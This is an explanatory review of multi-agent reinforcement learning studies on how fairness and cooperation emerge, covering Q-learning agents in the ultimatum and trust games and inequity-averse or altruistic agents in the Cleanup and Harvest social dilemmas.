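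Economists have studied the same problem in politics. Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, model two parties that share a fixed pie in every period. The party in power has the final say over the division, and power shifts by chance. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that a ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took power. It also reports that supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the use of power, can reduce compromise. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, find that the parties can sustain more of the best possible outcomes when the ruling party is less likely to stay in power. They point out that this contradicts the common presumption that a stable ruling group distorts the economy less.

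The threshold determines only when giving can last between agents that already give. Never giving is also an equilibrium at every γ, and agents that learn by trial and error may learn that instead. For giving to last, the agents also have to meet repeatedly and remember whether the other one gave. Without memory, each round is like a one-off game, and the agent learns the most profitable behaviour for each role separately.

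### Q-learners in the ultimatum game

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, reported an early result on how learning agents play a repeated ultimatum game. Two agents divide a pie of 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses the lowest offer it will accept from the same three numbers. They choose at the same time, so the responder never has to decide whether to reject a known offer of 0.3, which game theorists would expect a selfish responder to accept.

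The agents use Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with a value for every action in every state, where the state is the pair of choices from the previous round. Three offers and three minimums make nine states. Each agent has one table for proposing and another for responding, and the agents swap roles every round. An agent normally takes the action with the highest value, but with probability 0.01 it tries an action at random. It then updates the value of the action it took:

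$$Q(\text{state}, a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(\text{state}, a) + \eta\left[\text{payoff} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\text{next state}, a')\right]$$

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each update gives to new experience. With η = 0.1, the latest round makes up a tenth of the new value, so the agent forgets earlier rounds slowly. With η = 0.9, it makes up nine tenths, so earlier rounds have little effect.

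Zheng and colleagues measured each pair's behaviour after 100 million rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, most proposers offered 0.5 and most responders demanded it. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports that about 85% of choices were fair.

Nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 0.1, but fair and low choices were about equally common when it was 0.45. The size of the high offer hardly mattered, because the agents soon stopped using it.

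Learning had two phases. In the first, the agents gave up choices that led to failed deals or poor payoffs. A responder with a minimum of 0.8 got nothing unless the proposer offered 0.8, so responders abandoned that minimum early. Proposers then had little reason to offer 0.8, which left them only 0.2. An offer of 0.3 to a responder with a minimum of 0.5 failed every time. After about 60,000 rounds, almost every round ended in a deal, and three combinations remained:

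- an offer of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.5
- an offer of 0.3 and a minimum of 0.3
- an offer of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.3

In the second phase, the combination of a fair offer and a lenient responder disappeared because the proposer learned that it could offer 0.3 and still get a deal. Once both agents had settled on 0.3, the responder sometimes tried a minimum of 0.5. If the proposer then raised its offer, both agents stayed with the even split. If it didn't, the responder earned nothing and went back to accepting 0.3.

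An even split could also decay, because a responder who is offered 0.5 earns the same with a minimum of 0.3 as with a minimum of 0.5. Its minimum may drift down by chance, and the proposer can then offer less. But according to Zheng and colleagues, pairs headed towards one outcome or the other early on, and random exploration rarely moved them later. The 85% therefore seems to mean mainly that most pairs settled on the even split and a minority got stuck at 0.3, not that each pair was fair 85% of the time.

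### Patience and memory

Short-sighted agents didn't learn to be fair. In runs with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, only the combination of a low offer and a low minimum was stable. A responder that refuses an offer loses 0.3 immediately, and one that barely values the next round has no reason to accept that loss for better offers later.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, indicates how patient the responder has to be. Suppose one refusal permanently raises the proposer's offer from 0.3 to 0.5. Accepting 0.3 in every round yields a total discounted reward of 0.3/(1 − γ). Refusing once yields nothing now and 0.5 in every later round, for a total of 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing therefore yields at least as much as accepting if γ is at least 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

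The calculation fits two of the simulation results surprisingly well. Zheng and colleagues found fair and low outcomes about equally often at γ = 0.6 and η = 0.12. At γ = 0.9, the calculated tipping point is a low offer of 0.45, where they also found an even mix. One refusal usually isn't enough to change a proposer's behaviour, so part of the match may be luck. But the calculation explains why fairness becomes rarer as the low offer increases, since the responder loses more by refusing it and gains less if the proposer gives in.

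Forgetful agents (η = 0.9) failed in a different way. With γ = 0.9, they moved between states without a dominant path, and the combination of a fair offer and a lenient responder survived alongside the other two combinations. With γ = 0.1, responders accepted anything, and proposers had no stable preference. Proposers chose almost at random, so some offered 0.5 or even 0.8.

Zheng and colleagues also calculated when a single refusal is enough to change the proposer's mind. Suppose both agents have settled on 0.3. The proposer earns 0.7 per round, so its value for the low offer is 0.7/(1 − γ). Its value for the fair offer is 0.5/(1 − γ). If the responder refuses once, the proposer earns nothing in that round and expects the even split afterwards. The value of the low offer falls to

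$$(1-\eta)\,\frac{0.7}{1-\gamma} + \eta\gamma\,\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

The proposer switches to the fair offer when this is no higher than 0.5/(1 − γ), and so the boundary is

$$\eta = \frac{0.2}{0.7 - 0.5\gamma}$$

Above the boundary, one refusal is enough. The boundary is η = 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and about η = 0.31 at γ = 0.1. In the paper, it matches a change in how often a lenient responder received a fair offer. It does not mark where agents start learning to be fair. At η = 0.1, which is below the boundary for both values of γ, the agents became fair at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.1.

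Below the boundary, the proposer needs several refusals before it changes its offer. Repeating the same update with η = 0.1 gives 16 refusals at γ = 0.9 and 4 at γ = 0.1, provided the responder accepts no low offer in between. Patience makes the proposer slower to change, because it has built up a high value for the low offer, but it gives the responder more reason to refuse. The agents with γ = 0.1 stayed unfair because the responders accepted low offers, even though their proposers would have needed fewer refusals to change.

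The 16 refusals also help explain why pairs rarely changed after the early rounds. A responder that explores once in a hundred rounds almost never refuses 16 times in a row, and each low offer it accepts restores some of the value that a refusal removed. The proposer has not yet built up this value at the start of training, so a few refusals can matter much more then.

### The result with fixed roles

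Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with roles drawn at random each round and with roles that never changed. In the example above, alternating, random and fixed roles correspond to s = 0, s = ½ and s = 1. The results were very similar in all three versions. Even with fixed roles, agents mostly learned to make and demand fair offers, though less often as the low offer rose. These comparisons used only η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so they don't show whether fixed roles would matter for less patient agents.

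If taking turns had caused the fairness, fixing the roles should have removed it, as it does in the example where the weak agent has no move. But the responder in an ultimatum game can refuse an offer. It refuses to get better offers from the same proposer, and those benefit it whether or not it will ever be a proposer. Fixed roles also make refusal a more direct way to get better offers, because the proposer who loses the deal makes the next offer. When the agents alternate, the responder who refused proposes next.

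The fixed-role agents had fixed roles from the start, so the experiment shows that agents can learn fairness without taking turns. Nobody trained a pair with alternating roles and then made one agent the permanent proposer, which would test whether agents that learned fairness by taking turns keep it. The result may depend on whether the agents continue to learn and whether they can tell that the roles no longer alternate.

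### Do alternating agents expect to swap?

It's also unclear whether the alternating agents took their next role into account. An agent that proposes in this round will respond in the next, so its future reward should come from its responder table. The update equation in *Decoding fairness* doesn't specify which table that value comes from. The mathematical appendix takes the proposer's future value from the proposer table, as though the agent would always propose.

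The choice matters a great deal. The table below gives an agent's expected discounted total at γ = 0.9 if both agents kept to the same behaviour. The figures are calculated from the payoffs, not simulated.

| Current role | Even splits | Low offers, agent expects to keep its role | Low offers, agent expects to alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.11 |
| Responder | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.89 |

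A responder that expects to stay a responder gets 5 from even splits and 3 from low offers, but one that expects to alternate gains only 0.11 from even splits, because it will profit from making low offers itself in the next round. That gain is too small to justify refusing a low offer. If refusing moved both agents to even splits, it would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 4.89 from accepting. With these payoffs, such a refusal would not be worthwhile for any γ below 1.

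Taking turns could therefore make fairness harder to learn, because an agent that will soon be the proposer has less incentive to resist unfair treatment as a responder. The comparison with Binmore's foragers might suggest the opposite, but the foragers share food, which is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one. For these agents, each unit is worth the same no matter how much they already have.

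If the simulations follow the rule in the appendix, each agent is in effect two separate learners, one that always proposes and one that always responds. We would then expect alternating, random and fixed roles to give the same results, as they did. The alternating version would also provide little evidence about agents that understand they are taking turns.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites the same findings as evidence that fairness can emerge from reward-seeking alone, without outside factors such as reputation. It also cautions that other models of learning might reproduce the same patterns, and that results depend on what the agents can observe. The follow-up experiments suggest that the caution about observation is important.

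### Adding a reward for fairness

Zhang and colleagues kept the roles fixed throughout and gave both agents a second objective. An agent receives a fairness bonus whenever the two payoffs are equal, and nothing otherwise. It keeps one Q-table for its payoff and another for the bonus, and it chooses actions by a weighted average:

$$(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{payoff}} + \omega\,Q_{\text{fairness}}$$

The weight ω runs from 0, where only the agent's payoff counts, to 1, where only equality counts. The paper gives ω = 1 for the payoff-only baseline, which made 85% fair choices, but its formula and two other passages give ω = 0 for that case. The 1 looks like a slip, because the paper's results at ω = 1 are those of agents for which only equality counts.

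Proposers became fairer as ω rose, and their share of fair offers went from about 85% to nearly 100%. Responders changed direction twice. With a bonus of 0.2, Zhang and colleagues compared three weights:

- At ω = 0.2, most responders demanded 0.5, as in the baseline, and some pairs remained at 0.3.
- At ω = 0.5, proposers always chose to offer 0.5, and responders more often set their minimum at 0.3 than at 0.5.
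- At ω = 0.8, proposers still offered 0.5, but most responders demanded it again.

Responders can lower their minimum at ω = 0.5 because the proposers' own objective now keeps the offers fair. The minimum matters only when a proposer makes a low offer during random exploration. Accepting 0.3 then contributes (1 − ω) × 0.3 to the responder's weighted reward. Refusing leaves both agents with 0, which counts as equal, and so contributes ω × 0.2. Accepting is therefore better at ω = 0.5 (0.15 compared with 0.10), refusing is better at ω = 0.8 (0.16 compared with 0.06), and the two are equal at ω = 0.6. This calculation covers only the immediate reward, but it agrees with the simulations, including the finding that a larger bonus moves the changes to lower values of ω.

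As ω approaches 1, responders choose all three minimums about equally often, including 0.8. A responder with a minimum of 0.8 rejects every offer of 0.5, but an agent that values only equality is no worse off.

Zhang and colleagues describe the lenient responders as forgiving and compare them with people who overlook an occasional lapse. Such a responder might also be easy to exploit. It stopped refusing low offers because its partner is fair, so if a selfish proposer replaced that partner, it might accept low offers until it learned to refuse them again. The paper doesn't test this change of partner, which would matter in deployment.

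### When the proposer can't see the refusal

In another version, Zhang and colleagues gave the fairness objective only to the responder, while the proposer's objective was its own payoff alone. They also removed the responder's previous minimum from the proposer's state, leaving only the proposer's own previous offer.

When the responder's fairness weight and bonus were low, both agents ended up at 0.3 in almost every run. As the weight and bonus increased, the agents moved toward the even split, and at high values they almost always reached it. A responder that values fairness enough can therefore bring a selfish proposer to an even split, even when the proposer always holds the strong role. The same reasoning applies to a responder with disadvantageous inequity aversion.

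More surprisingly, fairness disappeared completely when the responder had no fairness objective, even though it could still refuse. With ω = 0 for both agents, this set-up differs from the earlier fixed-role experiment only in what the proposer observes.

In the revised version, a refusal no longer seems to affect the proposer's next offer. In the original version, a refusal puts the proposer in a new state where it can learn to offer 0.5, which quickly rewards the responder for refusing. In the revised version, the proposer is in the same state whether its low offer was refused or accepted. A refusal still slightly lowers the value of offering 0.3, but the next offer will probably be the same. A purely selfish responder therefore loses 0.3 by refusing and gains nothing soon enough to matter.

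The power to refuse is therefore not enough by itself to secure fair offers. Either the stronger agent must be able to react to a refusal, or the weaker agent must have some other reason to keep refusing until the low offer stops being profitable. For example, a single job applicant might struggle to influence an employer's negotiating software if it uses only its own past offers as input.

### Strict receivers and generous proposers

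The fixed-role model of Song and colleagues has two populations of 100 simulated people, one of proposers and one of receivers. Proposers offer 0.5 or 0.1, and receivers demand 0.5 or 0.1. The simulated people evolve by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and they tend to copy higher earners in their own population. Song and colleagues added AI agents to these populations. Some are generous proposers that always offer 0.5, and others are strict receivers that always demand 0.5.

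The strict receivers were much more effective. The difference depended on the selection intensity, which measures how strongly payoffs influence whom people copy. At an intensity of 0.1, copying was close to random, and a single strict AI receiver made both human populations fair. A single generous AI proposer made the human proposers fair but only some of the receivers. At an intensity of 100, people almost always copied higher earners. Song and colleagues report that about 58 strict AI receivers were then enough for full fairness, but adding only generous AI proposers had no effect at any number they tried.

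Payoffs explain most of the difference. A proposer that offers 0.5 always keeps 0.5, while one that offers 0.1 keeps 0.9 if the receiver is lenient and nothing if the receiver is strict. Each additional strict receiver therefore makes low offers less profitable. An additional generous proposer doesn't affect what other proposers earn. Strict and lenient receivers also earn the same amount from its offers, so they have no incentive to become stricter.

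If all 100 human receivers are lenient and 58 AI receivers are strict, a low offer still earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 on average, more than the 0.50 from a fair offer. The two would be equal with 80 strict AI receivers, so higher earnings for fair proposers can't be the whole explanation at 58. Human receivers can also copy the AI receivers in this model, and each one that does makes low offers less profitable.

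Generous proposers were more useful when combined with strict receivers. At the highest selection intensity, the effect depended only on the total number of AI agents, so 20 strict receivers and 38 generous proposers had the same effect as 58 strict receivers.

Song and colleagues then designed a proposer that offers 0.5 only to receivers who demand it and 0.1 to everyone else. About 8 of these proposers were enough at the highest selection intensity. They succeed where unconditional generosity fails because receivers earn more from them by demanding 0.5 than by settling for 0.1.

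This design assumes that the AI proposer knows each receiver's minimum in advance. It also produced full fairness less reliably, in about half of the combinations of payoffs and selection intensities tried, compared with about 88% for the unconditional agents. The two sets of combinations differed because the tests of unconditional agents varied the numbers of both proposers and receivers.

Song and colleagues suggest that strict receivers work by exploiting disadvantageous inequity aversion, but the simulated people in the model have no such preference and respond only to earnings. The model supports a simpler explanation, that refusals make unfair offers unprofitable. Refusals by Q-learning responders have the same effect, although here they work by changing which proposers other people copy.

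### Leverage without a veto

A weak agent may have leverage even if it can't veto an offer. In the trust game, a trustor can invest money with a trustee. The investment grows, and the trustee alone decides how much of it, if any, to return. The trustee is then like a dictator, but the trustor can decline to invest next time.

The review by Zheng and colleagues describes an experiment in which two Q-learners alternated between these roles. They learned to trust and to return money when η was small and γ was large, much like the agents in the ultimatum game. The review reports only the alternating version of the two-player game, so it isn't clear whether the trustees returned money to attract future investment or because they would soon be trustors themselves.

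The review also cites an experiment in which experienced human players trusted much less when they knew how many rounds the game would last than when it could continue indefinitely. This suggests that the prospect of future rounds supports trust, since a trustor's threat to stop investing has no effect in a final round.

The dictator game itself can also let players withdraw. *Emergence of Fairness Behavior Driven by Reputation-Based Voluntary Participation* (2023) models dictator games in an evolving population. Both players must take part in its benchmark, but they can abstain in its main model. A recipient still can't reject a division, but a dictator with a bad reputation may have nobody to play with. This gives recipients a different kind of leverage, which requires other players to know how the dictator has behaved.

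Without the responder's veto, the Q-learning ultimatum game would become a dictator game, and a permanent proposer would learn to offer 0.3. Alternating roles wouldn't help, because b equals c when the pie is fixed, so the threshold stays at 1.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran a game in which the recipient couldn't refuse the offer, and Song and colleagues didn't model one. The fair offers in these experiments therefore don't indicate how the same proposers would act in such a game.

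## How does an inequity-averse reward change what agents learn in social dilemmas?

An inequity-averse reward can lead agents of equal ability to cooperate where selfish agents fail, because it penalises them immediately for behaviour that hurts the group only later. Guilt, the penalty for being ahead (weight β), led agents to do work that helped the group but earned them no reward, though only when nearly all of them had this penalty. Envy, the penalty for being behind (weight α), led agents to fine others who took too much. One envious agent in five was enough, but the fines destroyed much of what the group earned.

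No agent in these experiments is stronger than its neighbours or permanently holds a better role, so the results show how the method works among equals, which is the easiest case for it.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In a game played over time, agents collect rewards at different moments, so applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to each step's rewards would be misleading. If two agents take turns picking apples, one earns less than the other at every step, even though they earn the same overall.

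Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals of recent reward, called traces. Agent j's trace at time t is

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

At each step, the old trace shrinks by the factor γλ and the new reward is added to it. The designer chooses λ, which sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from a subjective reward, which is its own reward minus penalties based on the traces:

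$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0)$$

In the original paper, a misprint makes the β term subtract an agent's trace from itself. The version above follows *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). Every agent can observe everyone's traces, so its policy can depend on whose trace is higher.

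For example, suppose γλ = 0.9, and agents A and B both have α = 1 and β = 0.25. A picks an apple in the first step, B picks one in the second, and neither picks one in the third.

| Step | Rewards (A, B) | Traces (A, B) | Subjective reward of A | Subjective reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.9, 1 | −0.1 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.0225 |

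In step 2, A is only 0.1 behind, because its own apple still counts for 0.9. Without the traces, A would be a whole apple behind and its subjective reward would be −1. B stays slightly ahead in step 3 only because its apple is more recent.

The traces also make the penalties last. If B had never picked an apple, A's penalty would have been 0.25 in the first step, 0.225 in the second, 0.2025 in the third and so on, for a total of 2.5 before discounting. The apple is worth only 1, so A would have done better to leave it on the tree. In general, an apple that nobody else matches brings a total penalty of β/(1 − γλ), which is more than the apple is worth whenever β is above 1 − γλ. A small β can therefore have a large effect, which may be why Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05, along with α = 5.

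### The two games

Hughes and colleagues tested this reward in two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest, each with five agents. All five can perform the same actions, see a 15-by-15 window around themselves and earn a reward of 1 per apple. Each learns independently with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its critic estimates how much reward to expect, and its actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the estimate. To gather experience faster, 24 copies of each agent play separate games at the same time.

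Cleanup is what economists call a public goods dilemma. Agents earn reward by eating apples that grow in a field. Waste builds up in a river and slows the apples' growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can earn anything until at least one cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the river is some distance from the field, so an agent that cleans gives up apples that the others can eat.

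Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the agents have to hold back instead of contributing. The chance that an apple grows back in a given step depends on how many other apples are within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that thins out a patch early on may cost the group hundreds of steps of growth.

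In both games, an agent can fine another by hitting it with a beam. A hit reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. A miss doesn't change either agent's reward.

To check that these games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then plotted what an agent would earn by cooperating or defecting, given how many of the others cooperated. Both games met their definition of a social dilemma.

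### Guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Ordinary A3C agents failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game. In Cleanup, adding envy didn't help, but adding guilt to all five agents' rewards led two of them to consistently clean large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour each penalty encourages. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which creates apples for the others to eat, and it soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can fine a neighbour that never cleans, but the fine doesn't make cleaning any more rewarding. The neighbour may then change its behaviour, but cleaning is only one of many things it could try.

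In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. The reward gaps between agents change quickly as apples appear and disappear near each of them, so the guilt penalty is a poor guide to whether an agent is overharvesting. Envy helped much more. A single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too much and they learned to hold back.

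An envious agent can benefit from fining a neighbour immediately, even if the target never changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent has α = 5 and β = 0, and its reward trace is level with those of three neighbours but 10 below the fourth's. Its envy penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 per step. If it fines the fourth neighbour, that agent's trace falls by 50 and its own falls by 1. It is now 1 behind the other three, so its penalty is 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. Including the 1 it loses by fining, its total loss in that step drops from 12.5 to 4.75. But each successful fine removes 51 from the group's total reward, the equivalent of 51 apples. Groups with envious agents therefore lost huge amounts of reward to fines, though they ate many more apples than selfish groups did.

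A designer who wants equal agents to share a resource would therefore have to decide whether to accept the waste. A fine that is only a number in simulation might mean damaged equipment or blocked access in a real system.

### Why an early penalty helps

An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples immediately, but the loss comes much later and is spread over the whole group. The agent has to learn which of its many actions caused that loss while four other agents are also changing their behaviour. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion makes the problem easier, because a defector gets more reward than the others as soon as it defects. A guilty defector's own reward is therefore reduced immediately, and an envious neighbour has an immediate reason to fine it.

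One test of this explanation was to delay the penalty. The benefit then disappeared, both for guilty agents in Cleanup and for envious agents in Harvest. This is good evidence that timing matters, since the delayed penalty still reflected the same inequality. If agents needed only a general dislike of inequality, they should have coped better with the delay.

The paper's appendix also explains why guilt and envy succeed in different games. Suppose that defecting earns one unit more than cooperating in the short term, and that a share p of a large group cooperates. A guilty defector is one unit ahead of each cooperator, so its penalty is βp. Cooperating is better when this exceeds the extra unit:

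$$\beta p > 1$$

Guilt works only once enough other agents cooperate. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents in Cleanup learn some cooperation early, so guilt can sustain it, but agents in Harvest learn to defect first, so there is little cooperation to sustain.

With β = 0.05, the condition could never hold, because p can't be more than 1. But the appendix treats the game as a single comparison, while the penalties in the experiments recur for as long as a gap lasts. Replacing β with the total weight β/(1 − γλ) gives 2.5 when γλ is 0.98, so cooperating is better once 40% of the group cooperates. This rough adjustment is not part of the paper's argument, but it shows how the small β could be consistent with the theory.

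Envy has the opposite pattern. Cooperators fall behind defectors, so they have a reason to fine them, and the more defectors there are, the stronger that reason is. In the appendix's model, the fines cost a defector more than a cooperator by an amount proportional to the share of defectors, 1 − p. If f is the strength of this effect, cooperating is better when

$$f(1 - p) > 1$$

With f = 2, this holds as long as fewer than half of the agents cooperate. Envy can therefore start cooperation in a group of defectors, but its effect weakens as more agents cooperate. The model assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest that they might, both because the behaviour that avoids fines may itself be cooperative, as in Harvest, and because agents that fine others may avoid each other for fear of retaliation.

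### Guilty agents are easy to exploit

Suppose four agents in Cleanup have a guilt term in their reward but no envy term, and a fifth agent is selfish. The selfish agent can stay among the apples while the others clean, since it has no guilt term to give it a reason to help. The others gain nothing by giving up reward to fine it, because they have no envy term.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when the whole population had it. This is a serious limit for agents that might meet strangers, because a designer can't give guilt to other people's agents. An envious agent is harder to exploit, but only if it has a way to punish free-riders. Without the beam, its envy would lower its own subjective reward without affecting the agent that was ahead.

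Hughes and colleagues mention two other limits. The agents react to rewards that others have already received, not to rewards that others are likely to receive, which is a problem in games with a lot of chance. The designer also has one more setting to choose, the mix of preferences in the population, and they warn that this choice matters particularly in games with unequal outcomes.

Another option is to reward every agent for the group's total, but an agent would then often receive rewards unrelated to its own actions. The larger the group, the harder it would be to learn which actions helped. Agents trained this way also adapt to the particular partners they trained with.

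### Choosing a ratio between one's own reward and others'

Social value orientation is an alternative to inequity aversion from social psychology. It describes how much someone cares about their own outcome relative to other people's. McKee and colleagues brought it into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020. According to *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, the method gives an agent an extra incentive based on the gap between the orientation observed in the rewards and a target orientation.

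Both orientations can be written as angles. Plot an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis, and draw a line from the origin to that point. The angle between this line and the horizontal axis is the reward angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right)$$

If the agent gets 8 and the others average 2, the reward angle is 14°. If everyone gets 5, it is 45°. An agent with a target angle of 45° is 31° off target in the first case and on target in the second. It is also 31° off target if it gets 2 and the others average 8, so being ahead and behind count equally.

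A designer can aim for a ratio other than equality, which the Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't allow. If the target is 30° instead of 45°, for example, the agent is on target when the others average 58% of its own reward. But the angle depends only on the ratio, so rewards of 1 and 1 are as good as 5 and 5, and the agent still needs its ordinary reward as a reason to produce anything.

McKee and colleagues also studied populations with mixed orientations. Hughes and colleagues' results suggest why the mix could matter, since envy worked in Harvest with one envious agent in five, while guilt worked in Cleanup only when every agent had it.

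### Combining altruism with fairness

An agent can also care both about how much others get and about how evenly the rewards are shared. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two in one formula. Their paper carries a 2022 conference date but appeared online in July 2026. For two agents, the utility is

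$$u = \left[w R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1 - w) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here w is the agent's selfishness, and ρ, which is at most 1, controls its concern for fairness. When ρ = 1, the utility is a weighted average, so the agent doesn't care about inequality as such. The paper gives ρ = 0 for this case, but that doesn't fit the formula. As ρ falls, unequal rewards give lower utility. With w = ½ and ρ = ½, rewards of 5 and 5 give a utility of 5, while rewards of 9 and 1 give only 4.

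R is the discounted reward that each agent collects from now on, whereas a trace measures the reward it has already collected. The difference matters in Cleanup, where an agent that has just cleaned has a low trace even though apples may soon grow for it.

Wei and colleagues tested their method with two agents of equal ability. They made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time, and trained each kind of agent ten times. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode on average. The last column of the table shows how evenly the agents shared the cleaning, from 0 if one did all of it to 1 if they did equal amounts.

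| What the agents maximised | Total reward per episode | Runs in which both cleaned | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined altruism and fairness | 310 | 9 of 10 | 0.74 |
| The group's average reward | 180 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Reward with inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 | 0.22 |
| Their own reward | 120 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

When the agents maximised the group's average reward, one cleaned and the other ate in every run. This reward gave them no reason to share the work, even though they produced fewer apples this way than by cleaning together. The inequity-averse agents did little better than selfish ones on average, and their results varied widely between runs. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined preference and in three of ten with inequity aversion.

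The comparison may favour the new method, because Wei and colleagues describe tuning its two parameters but not the α and β of the inequity-averse agents. Two agents are also a small group for a public goods game.

Altruism and fairness had separate effects in Cleanup. Making agents less selfish, by lowering w, increased the total amount of cleaning. Making them care more about fairness, by lowering ρ, hardly changed that total but made both the cleaning and the rewards more equal. Altruism on its own made both much less equal when w was very low.

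In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 720 per episode, compared with 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. These figures come from one training run per method, so they are weak evidence. The selfish agents stripped the map of apples but had the most equal rewards, with an equality score of 0.99 out of 1, because both overharvested to the same extent.

The best settings were also very generous. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so the other agent's reward counted more than twice as much as the agent's own. An agent with this utility would keep only about 2.6 when dividing a fixed reward of 10. This generosity is harmless when both agents share it, but a selfish partner could exploit it. The agents also tended not to punish free riders, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. This suggests that the method has the same weakness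 as guilt, though the experiments never paired these agents with a selfish one.

### Agents that can't see each other's rewards

All of these methods require an agent to know the other agents' rewards. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but different manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to share their cars' rewards with each other. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents can do without this information.

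In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. During training, it also receives the other agents' observations and actions, but not their rewards. It applies its reward predictor to their experiences to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It then uses these predicted rewards to build the traces and calculates its inequity penalties as before. Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN used a similar idea, but needed hand-written code to swap the agents' positions.

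An agent that spends all its time cleaning might forget what eating an apple is worth. To prevent this, the program stores examples of the agent's own rewarded actions and keeps training the predictor on them.

Mohamed and colleagues also added a look-ahead to correct the misleading picture that a trace gives of an agent that has just cleaned. It uses the agent's critic to estimate how much future reward the agent would expect in the other's position:

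$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma V_i(\text{next observation of } j)$$

The first term is agent i's estimate of agent j's trace, and $V_i$ is the critic's estimate. The fraction puts the two on the same scale. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a trace close to 1/(1 − γλ) and an expected future reward of 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying the second value by the fraction gives the first value.

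Mohamed and colleagues tested groups of equally able agents, five in Cleanup and seven in a version of Harvest. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a more recent relative of A3C. The researchers chose the settings using three training runs, then tested them on eight new ones. The table shows the group's total reward per episode, and then the lowest earner's reward. "Benevolent" agents gain when the others' average reward rises. The version of social value orientation here is a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and the others' average, not a target ratio.

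| Preference | Cleanup: total, lowest | Harvest: total, lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248, 5 | 211, 28 |
| Inequity-averse, sees rewards | 964, 96 | −1,935, −771 |
| Inequity-averse, predicts rewards and looks ahead | 1,353, 252 | 271, 0.3 |
| Social value orientation, sees rewards | 1,405, 5 | 744, 3 |
| Benevolent, sees rewards | 1,530, 0 | 657, 0.6 |

The results support the finding of Hughes and colleagues that inequity aversion helps in Cleanup. They also show that a high total can hide inequality. The benevolent agents produced the most, but their lowest earner got nothing, and the two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents that predicted rewards produced about 12% less, but each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

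The agents that predicted each other's rewards did better in the table because they also had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their total in Cleanup. Without it, they would have produced less than the agents that saw the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards made the problem with traces worse. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, so with a strong penalty for being ahead, it stops eating. In their tuning runs, agents that saw the true rewards and had a strong guilt penalty harvested nothing. This fits the earlier calculation that the penalty for an unmatched apple can exceed the reward for eating it.

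Group size also mattered. With true rewards, the total reward of inequity-averse agents in Cleanup fell from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven. With predicted rewards and the look-ahead, seven agents earned a total of 1,006.

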